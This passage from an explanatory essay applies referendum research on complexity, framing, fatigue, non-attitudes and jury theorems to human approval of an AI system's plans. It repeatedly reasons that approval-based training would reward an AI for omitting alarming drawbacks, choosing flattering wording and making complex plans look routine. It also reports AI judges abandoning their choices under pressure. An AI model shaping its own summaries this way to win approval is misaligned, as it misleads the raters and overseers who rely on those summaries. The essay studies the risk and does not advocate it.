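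If the measure would instead harm every voter by one unit, the same increase in error raises its support from 16% to 40%. When a measure affects everyone the same way, random errors of this kind pull approval towards 50% but don't reverse the majority. Defensive no votes lower approval for both good and bad proposals, so they would give an AI a different training signal from random errors.

Complexity can also win votes, up to a point. Hessami (2016), in *How Do Voters React to Complex Choices in a Direct Democracy?*, studied 153 Swiss federal referendums from 1978 to 2010 and measured complexity by the number of subjects in each proposal. As the number of subjects increased, the share of yes votes first rose and then fell. Proposals with more subjects drew support from a more diverse group of voters, but they also made it harder for people to estimate the personal consequences, which led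 to more rejections.

### Why abstention can help

In the Swiss model, 67.8% of people who favoured a measure voted, compared with 46.8% of those who opposed it. Complexity widens this gap because many of the people it would have pushed towards voting no don't vote. Knowledge also affects turnout. Stutzer, Baltensperger and Meier (2019) found in *Overstrained Citizens?* that Swiss citizens who knew a measure's title and content voted about 70% of the time, while those who knew neither voted about 30% of the time.

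Staying at home can be sensible even for someone who cares about the result and could vote without any effort. Feddersen and Pesendorfer explained why in a 1996 theory called the swing voter's curse. Suppose two residents are voting on the plan to close a pumping station, and a coin toss settles any tie. Both want the plan to go ahead only if it is sound. One is an engineer who can tell whether it is. The other can't tell, but thinks there is a 60% chance that it is.

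If the second resident abstains, the engineer makes the right decision every time. If she votes yes, her vote can change the result only when the plan is unsound and the engineer votes no. Their votes then tie, and the coin toss approves the plan half the time. Voting yes therefore lowers the chance of a good decision from 100% to 80%.

Abstaining isn't always best. If a third resident votes yes to everything, the second resident should vote no even though she thinks the plan is probably sound, because her no cancels the habitual yes and leaves the decision to the engineer. The argument also depends on everyone wanting the same outcome. If the engineer worked for a contractor that would profit from the plan, leaving the decision to her could be a mistake.

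Hessami and Resnjanskij see the Swiss pattern as consistent with this theory, but their split between the direct effect and the turnout effect depends on a questionable assumption. To separate the two, they needed something that affects whether people vote but not directly how they vote. They chose the closeness of the result, calculated from the final share of yes votes, and argue that one vote among roughly two million can't noticeably change that share. But anything that makes a measure popular raises both the final share and each person's chance of voting yes, so closeness isn't clearly independent of how people vote. An analysis using closeness estimated from pre-election polls gave similar results but has the same weakness.

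The direction of the overall effect is more certain than its size. In a simpler model that covers only people who voted and leaves out closeness, complexity reduces approval by an estimated 9.4 points.

Abstention matters for AI training because developers usually pay raters to answer every item. These raters are like citizens who must vote by law, a policy that Hessami and Resnjanskij warn may be counterproductive. A developer could offer a "can't judge" button and leave those answers out of the data. This would help only if the raters who press it are the ones who know least, and a fluent summary may discourage those raters from pressing it.

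### When there are many decisions at once

Voters may also struggle when they have too many questions to answer, even if each is simple. Augenblick and Nicholson (2016), in *Ballot Position, Choice Fatigue, and Voter Behaviour*, studied this in California, where a contest's position differs between ballots because the number of local issues varies. People who had made more decisions before reaching a contest were more likely to abstain or use a simple rule, such as voting for the status quo or choosing the first candidate listed. Augenblick and Nicholson estimate that without this choice fatigue, abstentions would fall by 8%, and 6% of the propositions in their data would have passed instead of failing. According to Fox and Hounds Daily's *Long Ballot Blues*, a San Diego measure could lose about 3% of the vote by moving from near the top of the list to the bottom.

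The comparison is strong because only the contest's position on the ballot changes. But the effect may not be general, since statewide measures in California and Texas show little sign that ballot order affects approval through fatigue.

Stutzer and colleagues also found no increase in status quo voting when Swiss citizens had more measures to decide. Their data covered more than 3,500 federal and cantonal propositions. The federal government chooses which federal measures share a voting day, so the researchers focused on the number of cantonal measures on the same ballot, which is less likely to depend on the content of the federal ones. People knew most about a federal measure when it was the only one up for a vote. Many cantonal measures on the ballot reduced people's knowledge of the federal ones but increased turnout.

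The results may differ partly because the ballots differ in length. Swiss voters usually decide on five or fewer federal measures in a day, whereas a Californian may have to vote on a long list of propositions as well as candidates for many offices. Stutzer and colleagues caution that a heavier load than the one they observed could still overwhelm people. Someone who judges dozens of an AI's proposals in an hour has a load closer to the Californian's, or heavier.

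### Following a recommendation

Swiss voters rely more on their parliament, which recommends a yes or no on each measure, when they vote on several measures at once. Stadelmann and Torgler (2013), in *Bounded Rationality and Voting Decisions over 160 Years*, examined 555 federal referendums and counterproposals from 1848 to 2009. When only one measure was on the ballot, a yes recommendation from parliament raised the probability of a canton accepting it by 46 percentage points. With three measures on the same day, the effect was 9 points larger.

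Persuasion can't explain all 46 points, because parliament tends to recommend some measures that the public would have supported anyway. The increase on busy days is better evidence that people turn to parliament when they are short of attention, but it isn't conclusive, because measures that share a day may differ from those voted on alone. As a second test, Stadelmann and Torgler compared measures voted on the same day and found that parliament's advice had 6 to 7 points more influence on the measures with lower turnout.

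Stadelmann and Torgler also looked at recommendations from seven major business, union and farming groups since 1945. Support from these groups made acceptance more likely, but their influence did not detectably increase when more measures were on the ballot. The researchers attribute the difference to voters' trust in their elected representatives.

This matters for AI because parliament often advises voters on its own proposals. Constitutional amendments that it drafts must go to a referendum, and citizens can call one on the laws it passes. Voters who follow its advice are then trusting parliament to judge its own work. A resident who can't understand the water system's plan may likewise trust the system's recommendation of it if the system has a good reputation. In that case, complexity would make her more likely to approve.

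### People who judge AI may lean towards yes

Lay raters can be generous even when a text is short and easy to read. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) asked communication experts and crowd workers to rate 200 conversations in which one person described a personal problem and another offered support. The ratings covered 21 questions, such as whether a reply would make someone feel understood. The crowd workers gave higher average scores than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions, and also agreed poorly with them.

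Three of the questions were about faults, such as dismissing the other person's feelings, so a higher score on these isn't more generous. But the crowd workers must have given higher scores on at least 15 of the other 18. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the workers gave speakers the benefit of the doubt by judging the intention behind a reply instead of its content. In one set of conversations, at least one crowd worker saw the reply as validating or understanding in 48% of those that the experts considered dismissive.

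People wrote the replies, and the raters scored them on scales with several points, so the study doesn't show how often a lay rater would say yes to an AI's plan. Experts may also be a poor standard for how a reply feels, since the crowd workers' scores were closer than the experts' to those of the people who had asked for support on six of nine questions.

Most published figures on yes/no approval of AI actions are about programmers. Claude Code, a tool from the AI company Anthropic, uses an AI agent to write and run code. In manual mode, the agent asks the user for permission before running a command or changing a file. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* cites an earlier Anthropic figure of 93%.

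Most commands are routine and safe, so a high approval rate isn't necessarily a mistake. To see whether people were paying attention, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers approved it 86% of the time. They refused about 17% of these commands early in a session, but only about 5% after answering 50 or more requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this loss of attention "approval fatigue".

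Anthropic used these results to argue for a feature that replaces most manual approvals with an automated check. The testers also worked in an environment created for the study, so they had less reason to be careful than people working on their own code. Lay raters similarly have less reason to be careful, since the actions they approve seldom affect them.

Users also check less in advance as they gain experience. New users let the agent run without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. By around 750 sessions, users do this over 40% of the time, according to Blockchain News. It also reports that experienced users interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Experienced users seem to step in when something looks wrong instead of approving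 each action. Some of the difference may arise because people who distrust the tool stop using it before 750 sessions.

The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of its requests to carry out individual actions. Many of the plan rejections may be requests for changes. Still, the difference shows that the same people can be strict or lenient with the same AI depending on what they have to approve and when.

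### What decides the direction of the error

Fatigue makes tired Californians more likely to say no and tired programmers more likely to say yes. A simple model of the choice can explain this. Let p be the rater's estimate of the probability that a proposal is good. Approving a good proposal brings her a gain G, approving a bad one brings a loss L, and refusing costs her c in time or trouble. She does better by approving when

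p × G − (1 − p) × L > −c

which means that p must be greater than

(L − c) / (G + L)

Voting no on a law keeps a familiar status quo and takes no more effort than voting yes, so c is zero. If a bad law would harm a voter twice as much as a good one would help her, she should vote yes only if she thinks the chance that it is good is above 67%. A programmer who refuses a command in the middle of a task has to stop and find another way to finish it. If that trouble harms her as much as a good command would help her, and the other values stay the same, the threshold falls to 33%. Someone who sees a 50% chance that each proposal is good would therefore vote against the law but approve the command.

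L matters when the default is safe, because a person who could lose something by approving can avoid that loss by refusing. When doing nothing is dangerous, as with a burst water main, the gain from a good plan is larger and the threshold is lower. Users see Claude's plans before most of the work has begun, so sending one back disrupts little, which helps explain why they reject so many.

Trust in the proposer affects p. The details of a proposal can move a rater's estimate up or down if she understands them, but otherwise her estimate stays close to what she already believed about the proposer. Complexity therefore makes her judgement depend more on trust. A yes recommendation from a trusted parliament can lift p above the threshold, while p for a measure from an unknown group may stay below it.

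A paid rater with no stake in the result has little reason to care about G or L. If she has to explain a no, or worries that it will make the developer question her work, approving is easier whatever the proposal. If both answers take the same effort, she has no self-interested reason to prefer either, and may answer out of habit or because the proposal has a pleasant tone. This model leaves out conscientiousness, and many raters will try to answer well even when they have no stake in the result.

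### What each error would teach an AI

Suppose the water system is at first equally likely to propose a simple plan or a complex one, and the two are equally good. Residents approve the simple plan 58% of the time. If complexity lowers approval by 5.6 points, the net Swiss estimate, they approve the complex plan 52.4% of the time. Under the training formula with β = 0.1, the simple plan then becomes about 10 times as likely as the complex one. If raters have to answer every item, the direct effect of 11.8 points may be a better guide. Approval of the complex plan then falls to 46.2%, and the simple plan becomes about 116 times as likely.

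A system trained this way would learn to propose simple actions even when a complex one would work better. It might, for instance, close one pumping station for six weeks when a schedule of short closures at four stations would cause less disruption. This caution would also block some bad plans that nobody could have checked.

However, the system can make its plan look simpler without changing it. In Switzerland, people who hadn't used the booklet were also more likely to reject complex measures, so they must have learned about the complexity in other ways. But a resident who rates the water system's plan sees only the summary. If the system writes that summary and raters are suspicious of complexity, it can earn more approval by leaving out the older main than by finding a plan that doesn't need it.

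Raters who lean towards yes also harm training when they are more generous to bad proposals than to good ones, as when crowd workers see understanding in a dismissive reply. If they were equally generous to every proposal, training would be unaffected, because it responds only to differences between scores.

Suppose reviewers approve 97% of ordinary coding commands whether they are fresh or tired, but approve 83% of dangerous ones when fresh and 95% when tired. With β = 0.5 and equal starting probabilities, training on the fresh reviewers' answers makes an ordinary command about 44 times as likely as a dangerous one, while training on the tired reviewers' answers makes it only about 3 times as likely. These figures combine users' approvals with testers' approvals, so they illustrate the mechanism but don't predict how a real system would behave.

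The commands in Anthropic's test were clearly dangerous to anyone who read them carefully. With a complex plan, even a careful lay rater may see no danger, and approval would give the system no reason to avoid that danger. If raters approve anything that doesn't alarm them, their approval rewards the system for leaving out alarming details and making a complicated plan look routine. Leniency also weakens any rule that lets a plan go ahead once it passes a fixed level of approval. If residents approve 90% of the plans they can't follow, a 50% threshold will stop very few of them.

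## How much do wording and framing change the answer?

A complicated plan can look routine or alarming depending on its description. A framing effect is a change in people's answers caused by describing the same proposal differently. Ballot measures provide good evidence of framing effects because officials sometimes rewrite a measure's title without changing the proposed law.

### Two titles for Proposition 8

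In 2008 Californians voted on Proposition 8, a state constitutional amendment to ban same-sex marriage. Its original title was "Limit on Marriage", and the summary explained that California would recognise only marriage between a man and a woman. That May, the state Supreme Court overturned an existing ban, giving same-sex couples the right to marry. The attorney general, Jerry Brown, then changed the title to "Eliminates Right of Same-Sex Couples to Marry". The Gospel Herald's *Poll* quotes both versions.

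In September the Field Poll, a long-running survey of Californians, tested the two descriptions. *Prop. 8 (Same-Sex Marriage Ban) Dividing 49% No* (DiCamillo and Field, 2008) reports that, among all likely voters, the new title raised opposition by three points and left support unchanged.

The effect was much larger among the 30% of likely voters who had never heard of the measure. Opposition in this group was 42% with the old title and 58% with the new one, according to Box Turtle Bulletin (2008), a blog that supported same-sex marriage. Support was 37% with the old title and 30% with the new one, according to a press report reposted by Mormon Chronicles (2008). The table treats the rest of the group as undecided.

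| Voters and title | Yes | No | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| All likely voters, "Limit on Marriage" | 38% | 52% | 10% |
| All likely voters, "Eliminates Right" | 38% | 55% | 7% |
| Had not heard of it, "Limit on Marriage" | 37% | 42% | 21% |
| Had not heard of it, "Eliminates Right" | 30% | 58% | 12% |

A 16-point rise among 30% of voters adds 4.8 points to overall opposition (0.30 × 16), which is more than the total change of three points. So the new title does not seem to have turned any of the better-informed voters against the measure. These figures are rough because few people in the poll were both unaware of the measure and read a given version. But the effect of wording on a total seems to depend on how many people rely on the wording, and nearly all lay raters of an AI's plan would rely on it, as that 30% did.

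It's harder to say which title produced the better answers. Same-sex couples had been able to marry since the May ruling, and the old title didn't reveal that. A voter who thought same-sex marriage was still illegal learned something true and relevant from the new title. Her no may have been the better vote by the second standard, which is what she would choose if informed. But the new title also emphasised loss, and we can't tell from the poll how much of the effect came from the information and how much from the emphasis.

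Another survey shows how far a vote can differ from a general opinion. In August 2008 PPIC (2008), a Californian research institute, found likely voters split 47% to 47% on whether gay and lesbian couples should be allowed to marry, but opposed to Proposition 8 by 54% to 40%. A spokeswoman for the measure's supporters blamed the new ballot language, which the pollsters had read out, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Bid to ban gay marriage trailing*. The poll didn't test her explanation. Another possible explanation is that some voters objected to putting a definition of marriage in the constitution. In October, 58% of likely voters told the Field Poll that it didn't belong there, including 41% of those who planned to vote yes.

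Proposition 8 passed in 2008 with about 52% of the vote, even though its new title was *Eliminates Right of Same-Sex Couples to Marry*. After a month of intensive campaigning, support had risen by six points and opposition had fallen by six.

### Experiments with different wordings

Researchers can measure framing effects more cleanly by giving randomly chosen groups different descriptions. Hastings and Cann (2014) showed 828 people a question on same-sex marriage titled either "Eliminate the Right of Same-Sex Couples to Marry" or "Protect Marriage". About 39% voted yes under the first title and slightly more than 50% under the second, according to The Journalist's Resource's *State ballot questions and the power of wording*. The titles mainly affected whether people voted at all, and few people switched sides. The effect was strong among people with no college education, with little or no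 effect among college graduates.

The biggest difference came from expressing the same tax increase in two ways. Rossier (2021) asked 502 adults about a tax increase to fund public education. When the measure described the increase as "one cent per dollar", 60% supported it, but only a third did when it was described as "a 22 percent increase", according to The Journalist's Resource's *Ballot measures* (2022). Both descriptions are accurate if the existing tax is about 4.5 cents per dollar, but people who don't know the current rate can't convert one into the other, so the increase will seem trivial or alarming depending on the wording. The sample was small and came from an online marketplace for paid tasks, so it represents the electorate poorly but the people who label data for AI fairly well.

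A much larger experiment, in the summer of 2010, tested whether endorsements protect people from slanted wording. Its 6,101 respondents came from an online panel that represented the US population. Each read one of two summaries of a measure to ban same-sex marriage, modelled on the two versions of Proposition 8, and one of two summaries of a measure on public funding for abortion. Some also saw which prominent interest groups supported or opposed the measures.

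The wording changed votes on both subjects, even though many people hold firm views on them. The effect was much weaker among people who saw the endorsements. Endorsements from known groups can therefore help voters who don't know what a measure contains and also limit the influence of whoever wrote the summary.

Access to the full text didn't offer the same protection, because people rarely used it. In a smaller follow-up in 2012, the researchers put a clearly visible link to the whole measure directly below the summary, and only 6% of people clicked it. If a developer attaches an AI's complete plan to a short summary, most raters will probably judge the plan by its summary.

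Another experiment varied only what the ballot question said about current law. Its 1,144 respondents considered five policies that affect the rights of minority groups, and some read that the right in question did not currently exist. That statement lowered support by about 8 points overall, and the least informed people reacted most. It was false in some states, so part of the effect may have come from misinforming people about the law.

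The wording made no detectable difference on same-sex marriage, although the other experiments had found effects on that subject. This may be because a plain statement about current law is milder than a title that promises to "protect" marriage or "eliminate" a right. Opinion had also changed considerably by the time of this later experiment, and more people may have made up their minds.

A single sentence of argument can have a larger effect than a change of title, especially if it opposes the measure. Dyck and Pearson-Merkowitz (2021) surveyed 956 Massachusetts voters and 1,000 adults nationwide on six subjects. They gave some people a short argument for a measure, others a short argument against it, and a control group neither. Opposing arguments reduced support by between 9 and 24 points, according to The Journalist's Resource. On second-trimester abortion, the opposing argument made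 people 9.8% more likely to reject the measure, while the supporting argument made them less than 1% more likely to accept it.

The effect was among the strongest on measures that take effort to understand. When people were asked whether passing a budget should require a supermajority in the legislature, the opposing argument made them 20.2% more likely to vote no. This fits people's tendency to reject what they don't understand. It also means an AI seeking approval for a complex plan has more to gain by leaving out a drawback than by adding a benefit.

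### Easy words

A description can also influence people without favouring either side, by being easy or hard to read. Shulman and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting Vote Choice and Election Outcomes from Ballot Wording*, tested this with 240 registered voters in Ohio. They used 64 real ballot measures from other states, all with no campaign spending. Participants believed Ohio was considering these measures. They read each one and chose to support it, oppose it or abstain, then read each again and rated how easy it was to process.

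The researchers scored the difficulty of each measure's text by how often its words appear in a large collection of English fiction. Participants found measures with more common words easier to read, and they were more likely to support measures they found easy. The proposed explanation is that easy reading feels pleasant, and people mistake this feeling for a favourable opinion of the measure.

The effect of common words on support through ease of reading was statistically significant in both halves of the research, but tiny in the first. In the second half, common words had a negative effect on support once the analysis accounted for ease of reading. Participants rated ease of reading after voting, so liking a measure may have made it seem easier to read. Because the texts were real, they differed in subject as well as wording. The analysis adjusted for how familiar, interesting and important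 each measure seemed, but plainly worded measures could still have been more popular for some other reason.

Shulman and colleagues also compared the laboratory votes with the real elections. The results matched for 55 of the 64 measures, or 86%. That is a modest improvement over predicting that every measure would pass, which would have been right for 49 measures, or 77%.

Ballotpedia found the opposite pattern in a larger set of elections. Among the 800 measures it examined, those with more complex language were somewhat more likely to pass, according to Lucas (2026), in *Ballot Language Wars Reshape Major Referendums Before a Single Vote Is Cast*. Ballotpedia measured complexity with readability formulas instead of word frequency, and its sample included measures with large campaigns. Both analyses compare different laws, so neither isolates the effect of simple words as well as an experiment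 with two versions of one law would.

### What a campaign adds

Survey experiments probably overstate how much wording matters in prominent elections. Participants read a description and answer at once, whereas voters may already have seen advertisements, read the news and talked to friends. California's 2010 general election made it possible to test the effect of wording on real voters. A court had ordered changes to the ballot language of two propositions, but Fresno County, through a clerical error, did not make them. Voters there saw the old wording while the rest of the state saw the new one.

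*Campaigns and the Mitigation of Framing Effects on Voting Behavior* uses this accident to compare the two wordings. Proposition 22, which concerned how the state and local governments share tax revenue, attracted little attention, and its wording affected the vote. Proposition 23, which would have overturned California's global-warming law, set off a vigorous campaign, and its wording had no significant effect.

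Fresno was not chosen at random, and its voters may differ from other Californians in ways that affect their views on taxes or climate. The same study therefore also ran a survey with identical wording in a place where neither measure was prominent. As in the 2010 experiment on endorsements, wording mattered less when people had other information to rely on.

Many measures get no such campaign. Shulman and colleagues report that, of 167 state measures in 2018, about 30% attracted no campaign spending and did not concern a social or moral issue. Barth, Burnett and Parry (2020) interviewed more than 1,500 people in Arkansas in the two weeks before the 2014 and 2016 elections. More than half didn't know there would be measures on the ballot, and only about one in four could name the subject of even one. These voters would first see most of the measures on the ballot itself, much as a rater first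 sees a plan on the screen.

Political campaigns behave as though wording matters. In 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, rewrote the ballot description of Proposition 39, a voter identification measure. The original began "Establishes additional voter identification and citizenship verification requirements", and the new one began "Prohibits citizens from voting unless they present government-issued identification". Supporters sued, a judge ruled for Bonta's office on 7 August, and the supporters appealed. Lucas, who writes for a conservative news site, mostly covers complaints about Democratic officials, but he also describes a Missouri case in which a court rewrote wording that a Republican official had approved.

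Nobody can tell how many votes such a change shifts. Craig Burnett, a political scientist who studies ballot wording, told Lucas that a researcher would have to run the same election twice to find out. He added that in a close election, it is safe to infer that the language mattered.

### Is there a settled opinion behind the answer?

If a new title can turn a yes into a no, the person may not have had much of an opinion. Political scientists use the term non-attitude for an answer that someone makes up on the spot without a settled view. The idea comes from Philip Converse, who in 1964 examined the answers that the same people gave to the same survey questions at different times. On several political issues, the earlier answers hardly predicted the later ones, and many people seemed to be answering almost at random. They may have wanted to be helpful or to avoid looking ignorant.

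Some unstable answers still reflect real concerns. A person may care about several things that conflict and answer according to whichever comes to mind first. Psychologists say that she constructs her preference when asked. Such mixed feelings were common in the Field Poll on Proposition 8. Among people who planned to vote yes, 33% agreed that the measure denied one class of citizens the dignity and responsibility of marriage. Among those who planned to vote no, 39% agreed that traditional marriage was a cornerstone of the country's heritage. Which of these thoughts comes to mind depends on whether the measure's title mentions rights or marriage.

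A constructed preference contains some information about what the person values, although the wording influences which of their values decides the answer, while a non-attitude contains none. Nobody can tell from a single yes whether the rater has a constructed preference, a non-attitude or a firm opinion.

In *How People Make Up their Minds*, Barbieri (2025) repeatedly surveyed 3,795 people in Switzerland and 3,555 in California, before, during and after campaigns. The Swiss were voting on a climate law and a minimum tax for large companies, and the Californians on two proposals to legalise sports betting. A sizeable share of voters changed their opinion during the campaigns.

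These changes depended on how strongly people felt about the policy. Those with strong views relied mainly on their opinion of its content, while those with weaker views relied more on their party. Intensive advertising could also change people's minds, but mostly among those who followed politics closely. In the experiments on wording, by contrast, the least informed people were affected most. The difference is probably that an advertisement works only on people who notice and understand it, whereas everyone who votes on a measure sees its title.

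Stability also varies between measures in polls of separate samples. DiCamillo and Field report that support for Proposition 7, a 2008 renewable energy measure, fell from 63% in July to 39% in late October. If the samples were comparable, at least 24% of voters must have stopped supporting it, and more if others began supporting it. Over the same months, support for a measure on the confinement of farm animals changed only from 63% to 60%. Perhaps people could judge the treatment of animals from the start but needed the campaign to learn what was wrong with an energy law.

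A change of mind during a campaign can therefore be a sign of learning, but it also shows how unreliable the first answer was. In Barbieri's first survey, people read only a measure's title and a brief description, and he treats their answers as an immediate reaction to that minimal information. Lay people who rate an AI's plan give the same kind of answer, but no campaign follows in which they might revise it.

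### The same greeting rated 10, 50 and 100

In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for non-attitudes in the human ratings that developers use for RLHF. In one dataset, PRISM, the same person rated an identical exchange three times. A user typed "Hello", and the AI replied with a greeting and an offer of help. The rater's scores were 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. If only scores above 50 counted as a yes, she would have rejected the exchange twice and approved it once.

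The researchers examined 44 such repeats in which the content was identical but the scores differed by at least 15 points. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, mostly because the content gave people no reason to prefer one score over another, and 14 as constructed preferences. For example, one person gave an AI's neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 points on one occasion and 54 on another. The reply could seem either balanced or evasive. Because the researchers selected these cases for their large score differences, the cases illustrate instability but don't show how common it is.

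A second dataset, PluriHarms, gives a better idea of how often this happens. People rated how harmful various requests to an AI would be, again out of 100. Three pairs of requests had the same meaning in different words, and in 281 cases one person rated both requests in a pair. The two scores were within 15 points of each other in 71% of these cases and more than 30 points apart in 17%. In the most extreme case, one person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a more technical version of the same request.

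Most of the ratings were thus fairly stable, at least for these three pairs. A 15-point difference may reflect loose use of the scale more than a change of opinion, and many such differences would disappear if the question were a plain yes or no. The difference between the 0 and the 100 would remain. The person who gave those ratings may not have understood the technical version, which is a particular danger when lay people rate complex actions.

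People whose ratings were less consistent than the median also rated requests as less harmful, by about 13 points on average. Excluding the most inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of requests. This would be a problem for a developer who expects unstable answers to cancel out.

But consistent raters are not necessarily better judges. Somebody who gives every request 100 points for harm is consistent and has a very high average harm score, which may explain part of the pattern. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering out inconsistent raters would produce a better reward model. They also accept that many judgements, such as choosing between a clearly good answer and a clearly bad one, reflect stable preferences.

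### Raters who defend a choice they didn't make

Another way to test whether people hold a real preference is to see if they notice when somebody switches their choice. In a 2005 experiment, psychologists asked people to choose the more attractive of two faces, then secretly swapped the pictures. Most people didn't notice, and explained why they had chosen a face they had rejected. The researchers called this choice blindness.

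Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, repeated the experiment with AI feedback. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of AI answers and picked the better one in each pair. After half of the choices, a new page showed the answer they had picked and asked why they had picked it. Four times per person, the page instead showed the answer they had rejected, under a heading that said they had picked it as the better one.

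Participants failed to report 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 reported none. One participant chose an answer explaining that people associate Lucifer with the planet Venus. The next page instead showed the rejected answer, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, and the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

The design made the swaps hard to spot, because the page showed only one answer and didn't say whether it had been on the left or the right. Some participants probably noticed and said nothing. About 40% showed some awareness of the manipulation at some point, and some of the justifications described the answer the person had originally chosen. The study doesn't show that the original choices were arbitrary, since a person can make a sensible judgement and forget it a second later. Rating platforms also don't usually swap people's answers.

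The experiment casts doubt on the common safeguard of asking raters for reasons. If people can fluently justify a choice they never made, a justification is weak evidence that they thought about their real choice. Participants' original choices also matched the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, compared with about 50% by chance. The answers may have been too similar for anyone to have a strong preference.

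Wu also tested whether AI models would judge more consistently than people, using 15 models from 2024 and 2025. After a model chose an answer and gave its reasons, Wu calmly told it that it had preferred the other one. Nine of the models almost always objected. But most of them switched when Wu described their choice correctly, said the other answer was much better and suggested they reconsider. Among the 13 models for which this test was valid, the median model changed its choice 91% of the time. Newer models may do better, but a developer can't assume that replacing people with AI judges removes the problem.

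### Random instability and the effect of wording

Random changes of mind do limited damage to training. Suppose that a share e of raters press the wrong button by chance. If the true approval of a plan is P, the approval that the developer sees is

e + (1 − 2e) × P

If e is 10%, a plan with 62% approval appears to have 59.6%, and one with 50% still appears to have 50%. Under the training formula with β = 0.1, the first plan becomes about 49 times as likely as the second, compared with 134 times without the errors. The plan with more approval remains the more likely one at any error rate below one half, as long as errors are equally common for both plans.

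Wu found a similar pattern in reward models trained on comparisons, after randomly reversing some of the labels. Reversing about 16% of the labels halved the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers in a small model, while a larger model required 33%. When Wu reversed 10% of the labels, the share of pairs that the small model ranked correctly fell by less than one percentage point, so a developer who monitored only that share might not notice the problem. Reversing labels on the closest pairs did much more harm than reversing them on clear-cut ones. This is worrying because AI judges also gave up their choices most easily when their preference was weak.

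Wording does more harm than chance variation in the votes because every rater reads the same text. If a soothing description raises a weaker plan's approval from 50% to 65%, that plan beats a stronger plan with 62% approval, and adding more raters does not correct the error.

### When the AI writes the description

Californians who dislike a ballot title can take it to court, and their opponents can defend it. Lucas reports that in June 2026 the highest court in Massachusetts removed a proposed income tax cut from the ballot because the attorney general had wrongly stated in the summary that a capital gains tax rate would stay the same. Ballot titles can still be slanted, but the official who writes one has to defend it in public and gets only one attempt per election.

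An AI that summarises its own plans can word each summary in many ways, and training makes the versions that earn approval more common, even without any intention to mislead. If raters prefer a summary that says "one cent per dollar" to one that says "a 22 percent increase", the system will learn to express costs in whichever unit makes them look smaller.

The Proposition 8 poll shows how strongly training could favour one title over another. Among voters who hadn't heard of the measure, 37% supported it and 42% opposed it under the old title, while 30% supported it and 58% opposed it under the new one. Leaving out the undecided, the odds of a yes were 1.7 times as high with the old title. If an AI starts out equally likely to write either title, training on these answers would make the old title 2.9 times as likely as the new one with β = 0.5, and about 205 times as likely with β = 0.1.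 The AI would learn to favour the title that omits the fact that the measure takes away an existing right.

Writing every summary in the same gentle style would still make the comparison unfair, because gentle wording hides more about a risky plan than about a sound one. Suppose the water system has one plan of each kind, and the risky plan relies on a main that burst twice last year. With frank summaries, 55% of residents approve the sound plan and 35% approve the risky one. With gentle summaries, approval rises to 60% for the sound plan and 58% for the risky one. Under the training formula with β = 0.1, the frank summaries make the sound plan about 3,600 times as likely as the risky one. The gentle summaries make it only 2.3 times as likely, so the AI would still propose the risky plan about 30% of the time.

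## When does the majority of a lay crowd track quality?

Adding raters corrects only the mistakes that raters don't share. When people err in different directions, their average can be better than almost any single judgement. Tech Policy Press' *A Modest Ox* (2021) retells the standard example, the statistician Francis Galton's 1907 account of a country fair where people guessed an ox's weight. Nobody was exactly right, but the average guess was only one pound off. An 18th-century theorem describes when this works for yes/no votes, and the same arithmetic shows how a crowd can be reliably wrong.

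### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the French mathematician Marquis de Condorcet studied groups that choose between two options by majority vote, as a jury chooses between guilty and innocent. His theorem makes two assumptions about voters, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* calls competence and independence. Competence means that each voter has the same probability p, above one half, of picking the correct option. Independence means that one voter's mistake doesn't change the chance that another voter makes one.

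If the number of voters n is odd, the majority is right with probability

P(majority right) = sum, for k from (n + 1)/2 to n, of C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

C(n, k) counts the ways to choose which k voters are right, and the rest of the term is the probability of each way. Suppose each voter is right 55% of the time. With three voters, the chance that all are right is 0.55³, or 0.166, and the chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.55² × 0.45, or 0.408, so the majority is right 57.5% of the time. With 101 voters, it is right about 84% of the time, and with 1,001, about 99.9%. The expected share of correct votes is 55% in a crowd of any size, but the actual share varies less in a larger crowd. With 1,001 voters, its standard deviation is 1.6 percentage points, so the share almost never falls below half.

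If each voter is correct only 45% of the time, a majority of 101 voters is correct about 16% of the time, and a majority of 1,001 less than 0.1%. Random guessing would be correct half the time, so voters who do worse than that must be responding to something misleading, such as a reassuring tone that is more common in summaries of unsound plans.

Training similarly magnifies small differences in approval. If residents are right 55% of the time about every plan, 55% of them approve a sound plan and 45% approve an unsound one. Under the training formula with β = 0.1, a sound plan then becomes about 55 times as likely as an unsound one that started out equally likely. If residents are right 45% of the time, the unsound plan becomes about 55 times as likely as the sound one.

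A crowd can also provide a useful training signal when its majority vote fails to separate sound plans from unsound ones. If 90% of residents approve sound plans and 80% approve unsound ones, the majority approves both. But the odds of a yes are 9 to 1 for a sound plan and 4 to 1 for an unsound one, and with β = 0.1 this makes the sound plan about 3,300 times as likely.

### How shared mistakes shrink a crowd

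The correlation between voters' errors, written ρ (rho), is 0 when the errors are independent and 1 when everybody always errs together. A crowd of n voters with correlated errors gives a share of correct votes that is only as steady as that of a smaller, independent crowd. The size of that smaller crowd is the effective number of voters:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

With a correlation (ρ) of 0.1 between voters, 101 voters are equivalent to about 9.2 independent ones, and 1,001 are equivalent to about 9.9. The effective number never exceeds 1/ρ, which is 10 here, no matter how large the crowd is. If nine independent voters are each right 55% of the time, their majority is right only about 62% of the time.

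A modest shared habit can produce a correlation of this size. Suppose a third of residents judge each plan by the tone of its summary, the rest judge independently, and both methods are right 55% of the time. The chance that two randomly chosen residents both go by tone is 1/9. They make the same errors if they do and independent errors otherwise, so the correlation is 1/9, or about 0.11.

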